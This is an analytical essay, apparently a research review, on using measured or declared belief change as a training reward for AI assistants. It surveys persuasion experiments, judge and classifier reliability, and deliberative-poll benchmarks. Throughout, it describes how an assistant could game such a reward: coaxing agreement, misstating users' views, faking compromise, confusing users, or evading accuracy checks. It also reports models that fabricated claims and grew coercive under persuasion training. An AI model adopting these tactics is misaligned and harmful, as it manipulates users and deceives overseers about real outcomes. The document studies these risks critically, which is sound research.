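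The predictions tended to be worst where they would be most useful for a growth metric. When GPT-4o had a harmful aim and tailored its arguments to the person, its own later predictions reached a correlation of 0.54. When it tailored its arguments towards a benign aim, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that blatant persuasion is easier to read. The pattern is only suggestive, because the size of the errors didn't differ reliably between conditions for three of the four models.

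They also tried existing tools for spotting manipulation, which rate qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and the use of manipulative tactics. Of the nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness reliably correlated with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was weak (0.14). A conversation can sound manipulative without changing anyone's beliefs, so a judge should look for signs of change in the user rather than score how persuasive the assistant was.

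Even agreement can mislead, because the assistant may be the one that changed its position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement, while others debated a chatbot that took a position. The participants' reported opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position shifted substantially towards theirs, and shifted further when it had personal information about them. A careless judge could see agreement at the end of such a debate and credit the user with a change that took place entirely in the chatbot.

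Jiang and colleagues found that turns in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to precede a change of position on either side. This suggests that personal stories could also mislead anyone trying to detect a changed mind, because a user who talks about her own experience may be reconsidering her view or giving the assistant a reason to back down.

### Classifiers on real assistant logs

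The closest thing to a belief classifier for real assistant conversations is designed to detect harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways an assistant could lead people astray: distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgements with its own, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their values.

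A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. These ratings measure only the potential for distortion. For example, an assistant that tells a user she is right about a government plot creates the potential for a false belief, whether or not she accepts what it says. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations.

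In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the researchers also looked for signs that it had occurred. They counted actions based on a false belief and expressions of regret, such as a user writing that she should have trusted her own intuition. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and taken distorted actions in 0.018 per cent.

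It would be useful for a growth metric to distinguish potential from actual change too. An answer with a strong objection creates the potential for growth, but only the user's later words or actions could show that growth happened. Actions are probably the better sign. If the supporter of the bypass later asks for help drafting a letter about bus lanes, that is stronger evidence of a changed mind than if she writes "fair enough".

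But most changes won't leave such signs. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone may act on bad advice, regret it and never return to the conversation to say so, so they consider their figures a likely lower bound. This lower bound depends on the classifiers producing few false positives, because at rates this low even a few would inflate the count.

Over 95 per cent of the severity ratings fell within one level of the human rating. On a four-level scale this is a lenient test. A useless classifier that labelled every case "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so it would pass easily on a sample with few severe cases.

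Two other studies of chat logs suggest how reliable such labels are. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a language model to label messages for a long list of behaviours. On a test sample of 560 messages, the model matched the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the raters themselves. Because two of the labels were especially sensitive, two researchers read every message the model had flagged for them. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts, so nearly two in five of the violence flags were wrong despite the model's respectable performance on the test as a whole.

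*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, which sounds easier to judge than whether the user had changed their mind. Two researchers labelled 300 conversations as completed, partly completed or not completed, and agreed on only 62 per cent, for a kappa of 0.25. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one of them 52 per cent of the time and with the other 39 per cent. Its labels depended largely on whether the user had a concrete task at all. Careful readers will probably also struggle to agree on whether a person has reconsidered her politics.

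The study also shows that agreement rates need careful interpretation because they depend on the mix of labels in the sample. Its sample contained equal numbers of each label, but the full collection is far from balanced. When the researchers adjusted for this, estimated agreement with the model rose to 72 per cent for the first reader and 81 per cent for the second, although the second reader had agreed with the model less than the first on the balanced sample.

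### When most positives are false

Rare events cause trouble even for a fairly good judge. Suppose 5 per cent of users change their minds during a conversation. A judge catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. In 1,000 conversations, 50 users change their minds and the judge finds 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who don't. Of its 135 positives, only 40 are real:

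40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30 per cent

The judge's accuracy stays the same in each row of the following table. Only the proportion of users who change their minds varies.

| Users who change their minds | Judge's positives that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% |

Researchers often test classifiers on balanced samples, as Chen and colleagues did with their pairs. A developer who sees the bottom row's result in testing might deploy the judge, then get one of the top two results on ordinary conversations. If 5 per cent of users change their minds, the judge's false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent for nine in ten of its positives to be real.

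For some purposes the errors hardly matter. If the developer only wants to know how many users change their minds, and has measured the judge's error rates, a simple correction recovers the answer:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05

This gives the right total but doesn't identify who changed their mind. Training is different because each flag rewards whatever the assistant did in that conversation. With these figures, seven in ten rewards would go to conversations in which nobody changed their mind.

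An assistant can also raise its score more easily by causing false alarms than by changing minds. Suppose it explains things so well that twice as many users change their minds, 100 instead of 50. The judge correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so its positives rise from 135 to 170. Suppose instead that the assistant changes no more minds than before but gets users to sound more agreeable, which doubles the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent. The positives then rise to 230, a gain of 95 rewards rather than 35. The correction that worked for the survey would also fail here, because the error rates that the developer measured before training would no longer apply.

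### Agreement, yielding and revision

In ordinary conversation, people use the same few phrases whether or not they have changed their minds. Suppose the supporter of the bypass answers the objection about new drivers by writing, "Yes, I suppose you're right." She may mean only that she has read the message and wants to move on. She may have held out through four rounds of insistence and then given up. Or she may have followed the argument and lowered her credence to 0.5.

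Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate the last two possibilities in an experiment on models rather than people. A model first answers a factual question. If the answer is right, the researchers suggest a wrong one without giving a reason and ask whether the model is sure. A model that then abandons its correct answer has shown "unsupported yielding". If the first answer is wrong, they supply a note with relevant evidence, and a switch to the correct answer counts as "rational updating".

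They tested four fairly small open models on questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to verify and mathematical reasoning:

| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates when the user claims the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

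The two Llama models were more likely to abandon a right answer under pressure than to correct a wrong one on good evidence. (The two rates come from different sets of questions, since the first covers only questions the model initially got right and the second only those it got wrong.) The change in answer alone wouldn't have shown which had happened. Ma and colleagues could tell because they knew the correct answer and controlled what the model was told before it changed its answer.

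A judge reading chat logs can check what the assistant said just before the user changed position. If the assistant offered a new fact or argument, the change might be a reasoned one. If it only repeated itself more firmly, pressure is the more likely explanation. This check isn't conclusive, because users can give in without reading the good evidence they were offered. Disagreement can also be a reason for doubt in itself, especially when it comes from someone who knows more about the subject, so a user who becomes less confident after being asked only "are you sure?" isn't necessarily giving in to pressure.

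A developer could use the same design to test the judge. One set of conversations would contain a good argument and a matching set would contain only insistence, with the same closing words from the user in both. If the judge gave the two sets equal scores, its scores would depend only on the closing words.

Ma and colleagues then tried to reduce yielding by training each model on examples of keeping a correct answer under pressure. This often worked, but in many cases it also made the model worse at updating on evidence. On the fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1's rate of yielding fell by 33 percentage points, and its rate of updating fell by about 50. Training it to update on evidence could also make it yield more. On the mathematical questions, updating on the reference note rose by 15 points and yielding rose by 12.

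Training on both kinds of example worked better. Llama 3.1 improved in both respects on three of the four sets of questions, but Qwen3, which already resisted pressure well before training, did so on only one. The researchers found that many of the same components inside the models were involved in both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

This matters for simulated users, whose stated beliefs already drift without good reason, but it doesn't show that people work the same way. To make simulated users more realistic, a developer might train them to resist pressure. If they also learned to ignore evidence, the assistant would get no reward for a good argument and would have to find another way to change their minds.

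### Coaxed and staged declarations

The easiest way to get a declaration is to ask for one. An assistant that ends every conversation with "Has this changed how you see the bypass?" will get "yes, a bit" from many people who are only being polite. These answers would raise the false-alarm rate in the calculation above, where the easy gains came from lowering it.

An assistant can have a legitimate reason to ask whether a user's view has changed. Tutors ask students what they now think to check their understanding, and "Where do you stand on this now?" leaves room for the user to say that nothing has changed. But the assistant chooses whether, when and how to ask, so it could learn to ask only the users who already sound agreeable. It would be fairer to ask a random sample of users a fixed, neutrally worded question outside the conversation. The developer would then be running a survey, however,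 and would lose the judge's main advantage, which was that it made surveys unnecessary.

A developer could instead tell the judge to ignore any declaration that follows a question from the assistant. The assistant might then learn to hint instead of asking, for example by remarking that most people come to see the bypass differently once they know about new drivers.

It is harder to spot when the assistant overstates the user's original view. Suppose a user writes that the bypass should take some traffic out of the town centre. The assistant replies that it understands why she is confident the bypass will solve the town's traffic problem, then explains that new roads attract new drivers. She answers that of course it won't solve the problem completely. Someone who skims the conversation will see a confident claim, a counter-argument and a more careful claim, which looks like a modification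 of her view. But her view hasn't changed, because the assistant invented the confident claim.

Taking the user's opening view only from what they wrote before the assistant's first reply keeps the assistant from influencing it. This works for ChangeMyView, where posters set out their views at length before anyone can argue with them, but assistant users often don't state a view that early. Someone who opens by asking what a bypass costs may not express an opinion until their fifth message, after four replies that could have shaped it.

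The assistant could also fake a compromise. It might begin by arguing that the bypass is a waste of money, gradually give ground, then announce that it and the user have both come to see how much depends on the old main road. If the user believed that all along, only the assistant's position has changed. The chatbot in Jiang's experiment gradually moved towards its users' views without any such incentive. To catch this, a judge would have to record the two positions separately and give no credit for changes in the assistant's.

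Tan and colleagues sorted ChangeMyView posts by topic and found that views about food and books were among the most open to change and views about governments among the most resistant, although knowing the topic didn't improve their predictions of which views would change. If every declared change of mind earns the same reward, an assistant has an incentive to steer conversations away from topics like government and toward topics like food.

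Requiring the user to explain the change, as the forum does, would make many of these tricks harder. An explanation in her own words would show whether she could state the argument and connect it to what she believed before. However, people increasingly let assistants choose their words for them. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest before nearly every message and sent its answer more or less unchanged. An assistant could similarly offer the supporter of the bypass a summary of how her thinking had developed, and she would only have to agree that it sounded right.

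## Selecting answers for the belief change they cause

A developer who doesn't trust users' declarations can ask them to rate a statement before and after the conversation, then train a reward model to predict the difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI and several universities, did this with real people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They were studying how persuasive AI could become, not trying to improve anyone's thinking. But the study is the closest thing so far to a real test of rewarding changed minds, because their reward model predicts much the same quantity as a measured-change score and they used it to choose replies for thousands of new users.

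### Measuring change against a control group

The three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues count 76,977 participants, but some people joined more than one study, so there were 42,357 different people. All were UK adults who take online surveys for money.

Each participant got one of 707 political statements at random, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they supported the policy, agreed it was a bad idea, and agreed it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating and averaged the three. Each participant then talked to one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, seven on average, and gave the same ratings again. The researchers had instructed the model to win the participant's support for the statement, or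 strengthen any existing support, without revealing that aim.

People in the control group mostly chatted about something unrelated, such as cats or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for people's initial ratings. If answering the same question twice shifts ratings, it does so in both groups, so the subtraction removes that shift.

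The subtraction works only for averages. Nobody can know what a particular participant would have answered after a chat about cats, so the change in a single conversation always mixes persuasion with noise. A reward model can average out some of that noise by learning from many conversations.

### How the reward model chose replies

The first study supplied 56,283 conversations, with ratings of the participant's opinion before and after each one. The researchers cut each conversation into partial conversations containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from a partial conversation how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end.

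The reward model therefore makes a prediction at every turn, but participants rated their beliefs only at the start and end of the conversation. The model had to learn from thousands of finished conversations which early replies tended to lead to a large change in belief.

It also learned to predict the participant's next message, whether she had given the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how she would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. These extra tasks made it less likely to memorise its training data. The researchers used only the predicted change of opinion to choose replies.

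In the second and third studies, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies to each of the participant's messages (20 in the third study). The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Chai Research's app had chosen replies in the same way, but by predicting whether the user would keep chatting.

A simple model shows what limits this method. Suppose the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with those effects. The expected gain from showing the top candidate instead of a random one is then

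1.63 × ρ × σ for 12 candidates, and 1.87 × ρ × σ for 20

Adding more candidates soon stops helping much. The gains depend more on how much the candidates differ and how accurately the reward model ranks them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared only candidates that followed the same persuasion strategy, which limited their variety, so they think the method can do better than their results show.

### How much more persuasive the replies became

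On the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points to an average effect of 7.3. On the leading commercial models of the time, it added an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. In the second study, the reward model produced no gain on commercial models (−0.08 points), but in the third it produced a gain of 0.80. The commercial figures below come from the third study.

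| Model | Effect without the reward model | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 11.8 | 12.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a good laptop, and choosing among its replies made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less from this selection because their candidate replies were more alike.

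The researchers also fine-tuned the open models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations to imitate what had worked. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. A developer who wanted to reward changed minds would therefore get better results from a model that scores replies than from a collection of good examples.

Telling the chatbot about the participant, including her age, politics and reasons for her view, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. This is mildly reassuring, given the experiments in which an assistant learned to single out susceptible users. But an average over thousands of people could hide large effects on a few of them.

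### More claims and less accuracy

The open models made 1.15 more factual claims per conversation when they used the reward model. Across the project, whatever made a chatbot more persuasive also tended to make it make more factual claims. Instructing the chatbot to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight persuasion strategies, beating a plain instruction to be persuasive by 2.29 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that, across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

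If that estimate also applies to the reward model, the extra claims account for about 0.35 of its 2.32 points. The rest may come from choosing more relevant facts or wording them better.

To check accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and a version of it with web search to rate each claim from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81 per cent met that threshold.

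The reward model lowered accuracy slightly, but the researchers could show this only for the open models. Other causes lowered accuracy more.

| What changed | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Reward model added to commercial models (third study) | +0.80 | −0.30 (could be chance) |
| Open models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
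| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

OpenAI, not the researchers, made the change in the last row. Some difference in how the company trained the two versions affected both persuasion and accuracy more than a reward model built to persuade did. The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

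The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. The most likely explanation is that a chatbot made to produce more facts runs short of accurate ones.

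This is fairly good news for a growth metric, because it suggests that a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. The open models were more accurate after fine-tuning, and with the reward model added they were as persuasive as the other models that had it. If the effects of fine-tuning and the reward model on accuracy add up, the combination was about 2.7 points more accurate than the original models and over 2 points more persuasive.

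Participants couldn't have provided the check themselves. When the reward model chose the open models' replies, participants rated the conversations 3.28 points out of 100 more informative, even though the replies were less accurate. A developer who asked users how much they had learned would have seen an improvement.

Another strategy, deep canvassing, was 1.53 points less persuasive than the plain instruction to persuade. It involves asking people open questions about their views, repeating back what they say and helping them reach conclusions through their own reflection. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may be worse at it than people are. Even so, a reward for immediate belief change would have encouraged an assistant to ask fewer questions and recite more facts, which should worry anyone who hopes such a reward would produce a good tutor.

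### Training on belief change

Choosing among replies is limited to what the chatbot would write in a dozen tries, but training isn't, because it changes what the chatbot writes.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training two small Qwen3 models with a reward only for shifting a simulated listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. On a set of test cases named after London's Old Bailey court, the models invented about one claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. They also became more coercive, writing lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

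In the human experiment, invented evidence did not help Llama succeed with people, yet it became much more common once training rewarded success with a simulated listener. One possible reason is that a simulated listener cannot look anything up and has little reason to be suspicious, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The model fabricated more when the simulated listener was harder to persuade. By the end of training, it used false information at a rate of 0.73 against a neutral listener and nearly 1 against a stubborn one. Developers therefore can't assume that resistant simulated users will force an assistant to find better arguments.

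### How long the change lasted

A month after the first study, the researchers asked participants for their ratings again. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In the part of the study that also tested a written message of about 200 words, the results were:

| | Immediately | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 points | 3.17 points |
| Written message from GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 |

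The conversation was clearly more persuasive than the reading material on the day, but a month later their effects were almost equal. The later figures are imprecise, and the conversation may have kept a modest advantage. A developer who measured belief change on the day would have concluded that conversation worked far better than reading, and might have been mostly wrong about the lasting effect.

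At the end of the session, the researchers told participants that the AI had been trying to persuade them and encouraged them to reflect on any change in their views. Part of the effect lasted despite this disclosure, but it could still rest on a false claim, because the disclosure didn't identify which claims were wrong.

Nobody has measured how long the extra 2.32 points from the reward model on open models lasted, because the follow-up covered only GPT-4o without the reward model. The gain may have persisted or disappeared within a day.

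People also act on what AI persuades them of, at least immediately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI moved attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers did. A growth score based on what users do after a conversation would therefore still have to account for why they did it.

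### Rewarding change in either direction

All of these persuaders had a side to argue. The same goes for the people in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), who earned $1, up to a limit of $5, for every 20 points they moved another participant in the direction the researchers had assigned. A growth reward might have no assigned side and treat any change as a success. If s is +1 when the assistant argues for the claim and −1 when it argues against, the two rewards are

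directed: s × (credence after − credence before)

undirected: |credence after − credence before|

Dropping the assigned side would stop a company or government that ran the assistant from using the reward to push everybody towards the same opinion. But the assistant would still earn more reward by being more persuasive, and it could now push people in whichever direction was easier.

That direction will often be away from what the user believes. The supporter of the bypass starts at 0.8, so her credence can rise by at most 0.2 but can fall by 0.8. In the persuasion data, the average effect was also larger among participants who had disagreed with the statement at the start (15.2 points) than among all participants (9.4 points). An assistant with an undirected reward would probably learn to argue against whatever each user thinks.

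The reward grows the further the user's belief moves, whether or not the evidence justifies the change, so it can encourage more counter-arguments than the evidence warrants. If the user gives a true claim a credence of 0.95, the assistant can earn at most 0.05 by confirming it, but up to 0.95 by casting doubt on it. A directed reward with randomly assigned sides would at least have the assistant argue for the truth half the time.

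The undirected reward also pays for noise. Suppose each of a user's ratings varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a conversation has no effect, the directed changes average out to zero over many users. The undirected changes can't cancel because they are never negative, and they average

5 × 2/√π ≈ 5.6 points

That is more than twice what the reward model added on the open models. A developer could measure this in a control group and subtract it, but the assistant could then gain by confusing people, since confused users give more erratic ratings.

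The two rewards differ more when every turn is scored. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) proposes a training method that measures a simulated user's belief after each message, using the probabilities the simulating model gives to its possible answers, and rewards the change since the previous message. If the changes keep their signs, they add up to the last belief minus the first, but if only their sizes count, the total also rewards moving the user back and forth. The method also needs direct access to the user's answer probabilities, which is possible with a language model but not with a person.

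An undirected reward therefore removes the operator's agenda but not the incentive to manipulate.

### Penalties, delays and second thoughts

The simplest fix is to subtract a penalty for each false claim. If each claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion, one with a probability q of being false is still worth making unless the penalty is more than 0.30/q. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations they tested. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed 1 point of belief change. Since invented evidence didn't help to persuade people, the assistant might lose little persuasiveness by avoiding it.

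The penalty should depend on the number of false claims, not their share. If 3 of its 10 claims were false, an assistant could halve the share by adding 10 undisputed facts. It could also avoid the penalty by being vague, because a checker can't easily mark a claim like "many towns have regretted their bypasses" as false. The checker agreed well with human professionals, but this was measured on conversations in which no chatbot was trying to evade it.

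No accuracy penalty would stop an assistant from choosing only the true facts that support its case. In the experiments on flattery, people became more extreme mostly because of one-sided facts. A penalty for leaving out the best opposing evidence would help, but it would require a list of objections for each topic, as a score for balance would.

A second repair is to wait a month before measuring the change. This would remove changes that came from politeness or a passing mood, and it might well alter which methods looked best, as it did for the written message. But detecting an effect of 3.17 points as reliably as one of 8.80 takes nearly eight times as many people, even if everyone comes back to answer. To avoid waiting a month after every training conversation, a developer could follow up one large group of users, train a reward model to predict their later ratings from the original conversations,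 and use those predictions from then on. Even with the delay, the assistant could still earn reward for causing a false belief that lasts.

The developer could also ask users, some weeks later, whether they endorse the change. The study already included part of this. After the second rating, participants saw both scores and explained in their own words why the scores differed, much as a ChangeMyView poster has to explain a delta. But participants wrote these explanations minutes after talking to the AI, and the reward model didn't learn to predict them.

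As with Bob and his conspiracy theories, the person approving of the change would already have been changed by it. People also like to seem consistent, and may defend a new opinion just because they have stated it. The question would be a better test if users first saw material that the assistant hadn't written. For example, the supporter of the bypass could read corrections of any errors the assistant made and the best reply from someone who still favours the road, and then say whether she stands by her new credence.

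The developer would also have to keep the assistant from preparing her for the question. This would be hard if she talks to it every day, because it could bring up the bypass a few more times before the month ended.

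## Comparing belief change with deliberative polls

Before rewarding an assistant for changing users' beliefs, a developer needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Most political proposals have no agreed answer to score against, and a company that chose the right opinions would be trying to set its users' politics. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to avoid both problems by comparing an assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll. Such a poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they receive a balanced briefing and take part in moderated discussion. If the assistant moves opinions in the same direction as the poll did, the paper treats this as a sign that the assistant's influence is mostly good.

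The aim isn't to keep opinions from changing. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model rewarded for leaving views unchanged might stop users from changing their minds even when they want to.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in 1988 to learn what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers first survey a sample of the public, then send them briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with different views has already checked these materials for balance. Over a weekend, participants discuss the arguments in small moderated groups and put questions to panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the original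 survey again. Their answers are confidential and nobody tries to reach a consensus, so participants feel less pressure to go along with the group.

According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run more than 150 deliberative polls, and opinions can change a lot. In a British poll in January 2010, support for full disclosure of politicians' and officials' communications with lobbyists fell from 89 to 59 per cent.

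In September 2019, 526 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals at an event called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how participants met in groups of about 13 and rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. Democrats and Republicans started out deeply divided on 26 of the proposals. By the end, the two parties had moved closer on 22 of those, and the movement was statistically significant on 19 (Stanford News, 2021).

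Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier polls, people who received the information without the discussion hardly changed their opinions. An assistant can supply information and a kind of discussion, but not a group of fellow citizens to talk with, so it might well affect people differently.

### Why a poll might serve as a standard

Hewitt and colleagues think a deliberative poll avoids the main worries about persuasion. People who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair way to discuss them, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinion should move. Participants hear from opponents and from experts on several sides, so their new opinions probably reflect what they have learned. Those who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise good reasons, which respects their independence.

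The comparison works only if participants' views change mostly because of information, reflection and discussion. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption. Confidential questionnaires reduce social pressure but can't remove it, and a participant may defer to the most confident speaker in her group.

Unlike a reward for measured belief change, a deliberative poll treats an unchanged opinion as a result. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum*, report on a poll about AI chatbots and note that opinions that survive all the counter-arguments are considered judgements too. If a poll on the bypass left average support unchanged, an assistant that shifted the average would have departed from the standard set by the poll.

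### Six assistants and 65 proposals

Hewitt and colleagues took their proposals from four American polls, or the American part of them:

| Poll | Participants | Subject | Proposals used |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emissions and energy sources | 12 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Voting rules | 8 |
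| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave | 36 |

They then recruited 4,088 Americans through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant rated the proposals in one of 12 topics, such as tax reform, and talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters, chosen at random, discussed their topic. The rest formed a control group and talked about travel. The control group was especially important because more than half the proposals were about chatbots, and using a chatbot might itself change what people think of chatbots.

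Nobody instructed the models to persuade participants. In the discussion group, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants saw a suggestion to use the chatbot as a discussion partner to explore their own views. They sent an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes, then rated the proposals again.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after these conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after a conversation. The association was statistically significant for US policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), and it held within groups defined by party or initial opinion. The researchers found no evidence of an association in the control group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so they attribute the shifts to discussing the topic.

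The control group's result is less conclusive than it looks because the group had a third as many people as the discussion group. Its averages were therefore about 1.7 times as noisy, which would make a real association harder to detect. Comparing the two associations directly would be a stronger test.

A leaning shared by the assistant and the poll participants could also produce some of the association. Twelve of the 29 proposals on US policy came from the climate poll. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), participants in that poll changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. An assistant with a mild bias towards climate action would match many of those shifts even if it did not help anyone deliberate.

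The six models had very similar effects. Only one of the 12 topics, emission targets, showed a significant difference between them (p = 0.01), and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of topics tested. Even if the models were identical, there would be an 11 per cent chance of at least one result that extreme. Hewitt and colleagues find the similarity reassuring, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences. Participants rated DeepSeek's conversations as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, but gave GPT-5 significantly lower marks than other models on most of these qualities. Users' ratings of a conversation were evidently a poor guide to how much it had influenced them.

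### Reported change and measured change

After the conversation, participants said whether the chatbot had changed their views on any of the proposals. In the discussion group, 44.0 per cent said it had for US policy and 43.8 per cent for chatbots. The absolute difference between each person's two ratings averaged 0.94 points for US policy and 1.30 for chatbots, on the scale from 0 to 10.

The two measures don't match well. Ratings moved 38 per cent more on chatbots than on US policy, yet almost the same share of people said their views had changed. One possible reason is that people have thought less about how a chatbot should behave than about taxes, so their ratings vary more between surveys even when their views haven't changed.

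Like the undirected reward for belief change, this measure counts noise as change, and noise alone can produce gaps of about this size. If nobody's opinion changes and the difference between two ratings follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the average gap is

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × σ

A standard deviation of 1.2 would be enough to produce the 0.94 points for US policy, and 1.6 would produce the 1.30 points for chatbots. The paper doesn't report the control group's average gap, which would help show how much of this was noise.

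The average gap would therefore be a poor reward, and not only because it starts well above zero. It also hardly responds to real changes of opinion:

| What the conversation does | Noise (standard deviation) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Raises everyone's opinion by 0.3 points | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Raises everyone's opinion by 0.5 points | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Nothing, but makes answers more erratic | 1.2 | 0.96 |

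An assistant that left people slightly confused would earn more than one that moved every user's opinion by half a point.

Noise can also look like open-mindedness. In the climate poll, some members of the control group who started with extreme scores moved towards the middle without deliberating. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* attributes this to mean reversion. If someone's first answer is unusually high, perhaps because she misread the question, her next one will probably be lower. A reward for softening strong opinions would give the assistant credit for this shift.

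Averaging signed changes over many people removes most of the noise. About 255 people discussed each topic, so if individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average change has a standard error of about 1.2/√255, or 0.08 points. DeliberationBench can therefore detect small shifts in a group. But a reward signal has to score single conversations, where the noise isn't averaged out.

### Opinions spread out instead of converging

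The average opinion in two groups can shift by the same amount while disagreement shrinks in one group and grows in the other. Suppose two people rate a proposal 3 and 7, averaging 5. After a deliberative poll they might rate it 5 and 6, and after talking to an assistant, 3 and 8. The average rises to 5.5 in both cases, but the two people end up closer together after the poll and further apart after talking to the assistant.

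Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Hewitt and colleagues compared the spread of opinion before and after, and in an extra analysis that they hadn't planned in advance, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican:

| | Conversations with assistants | Original polls |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion on US policy (standard deviation) | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Spread of opinion on chatbots (standard deviation) | +0.10 | −0.13 |
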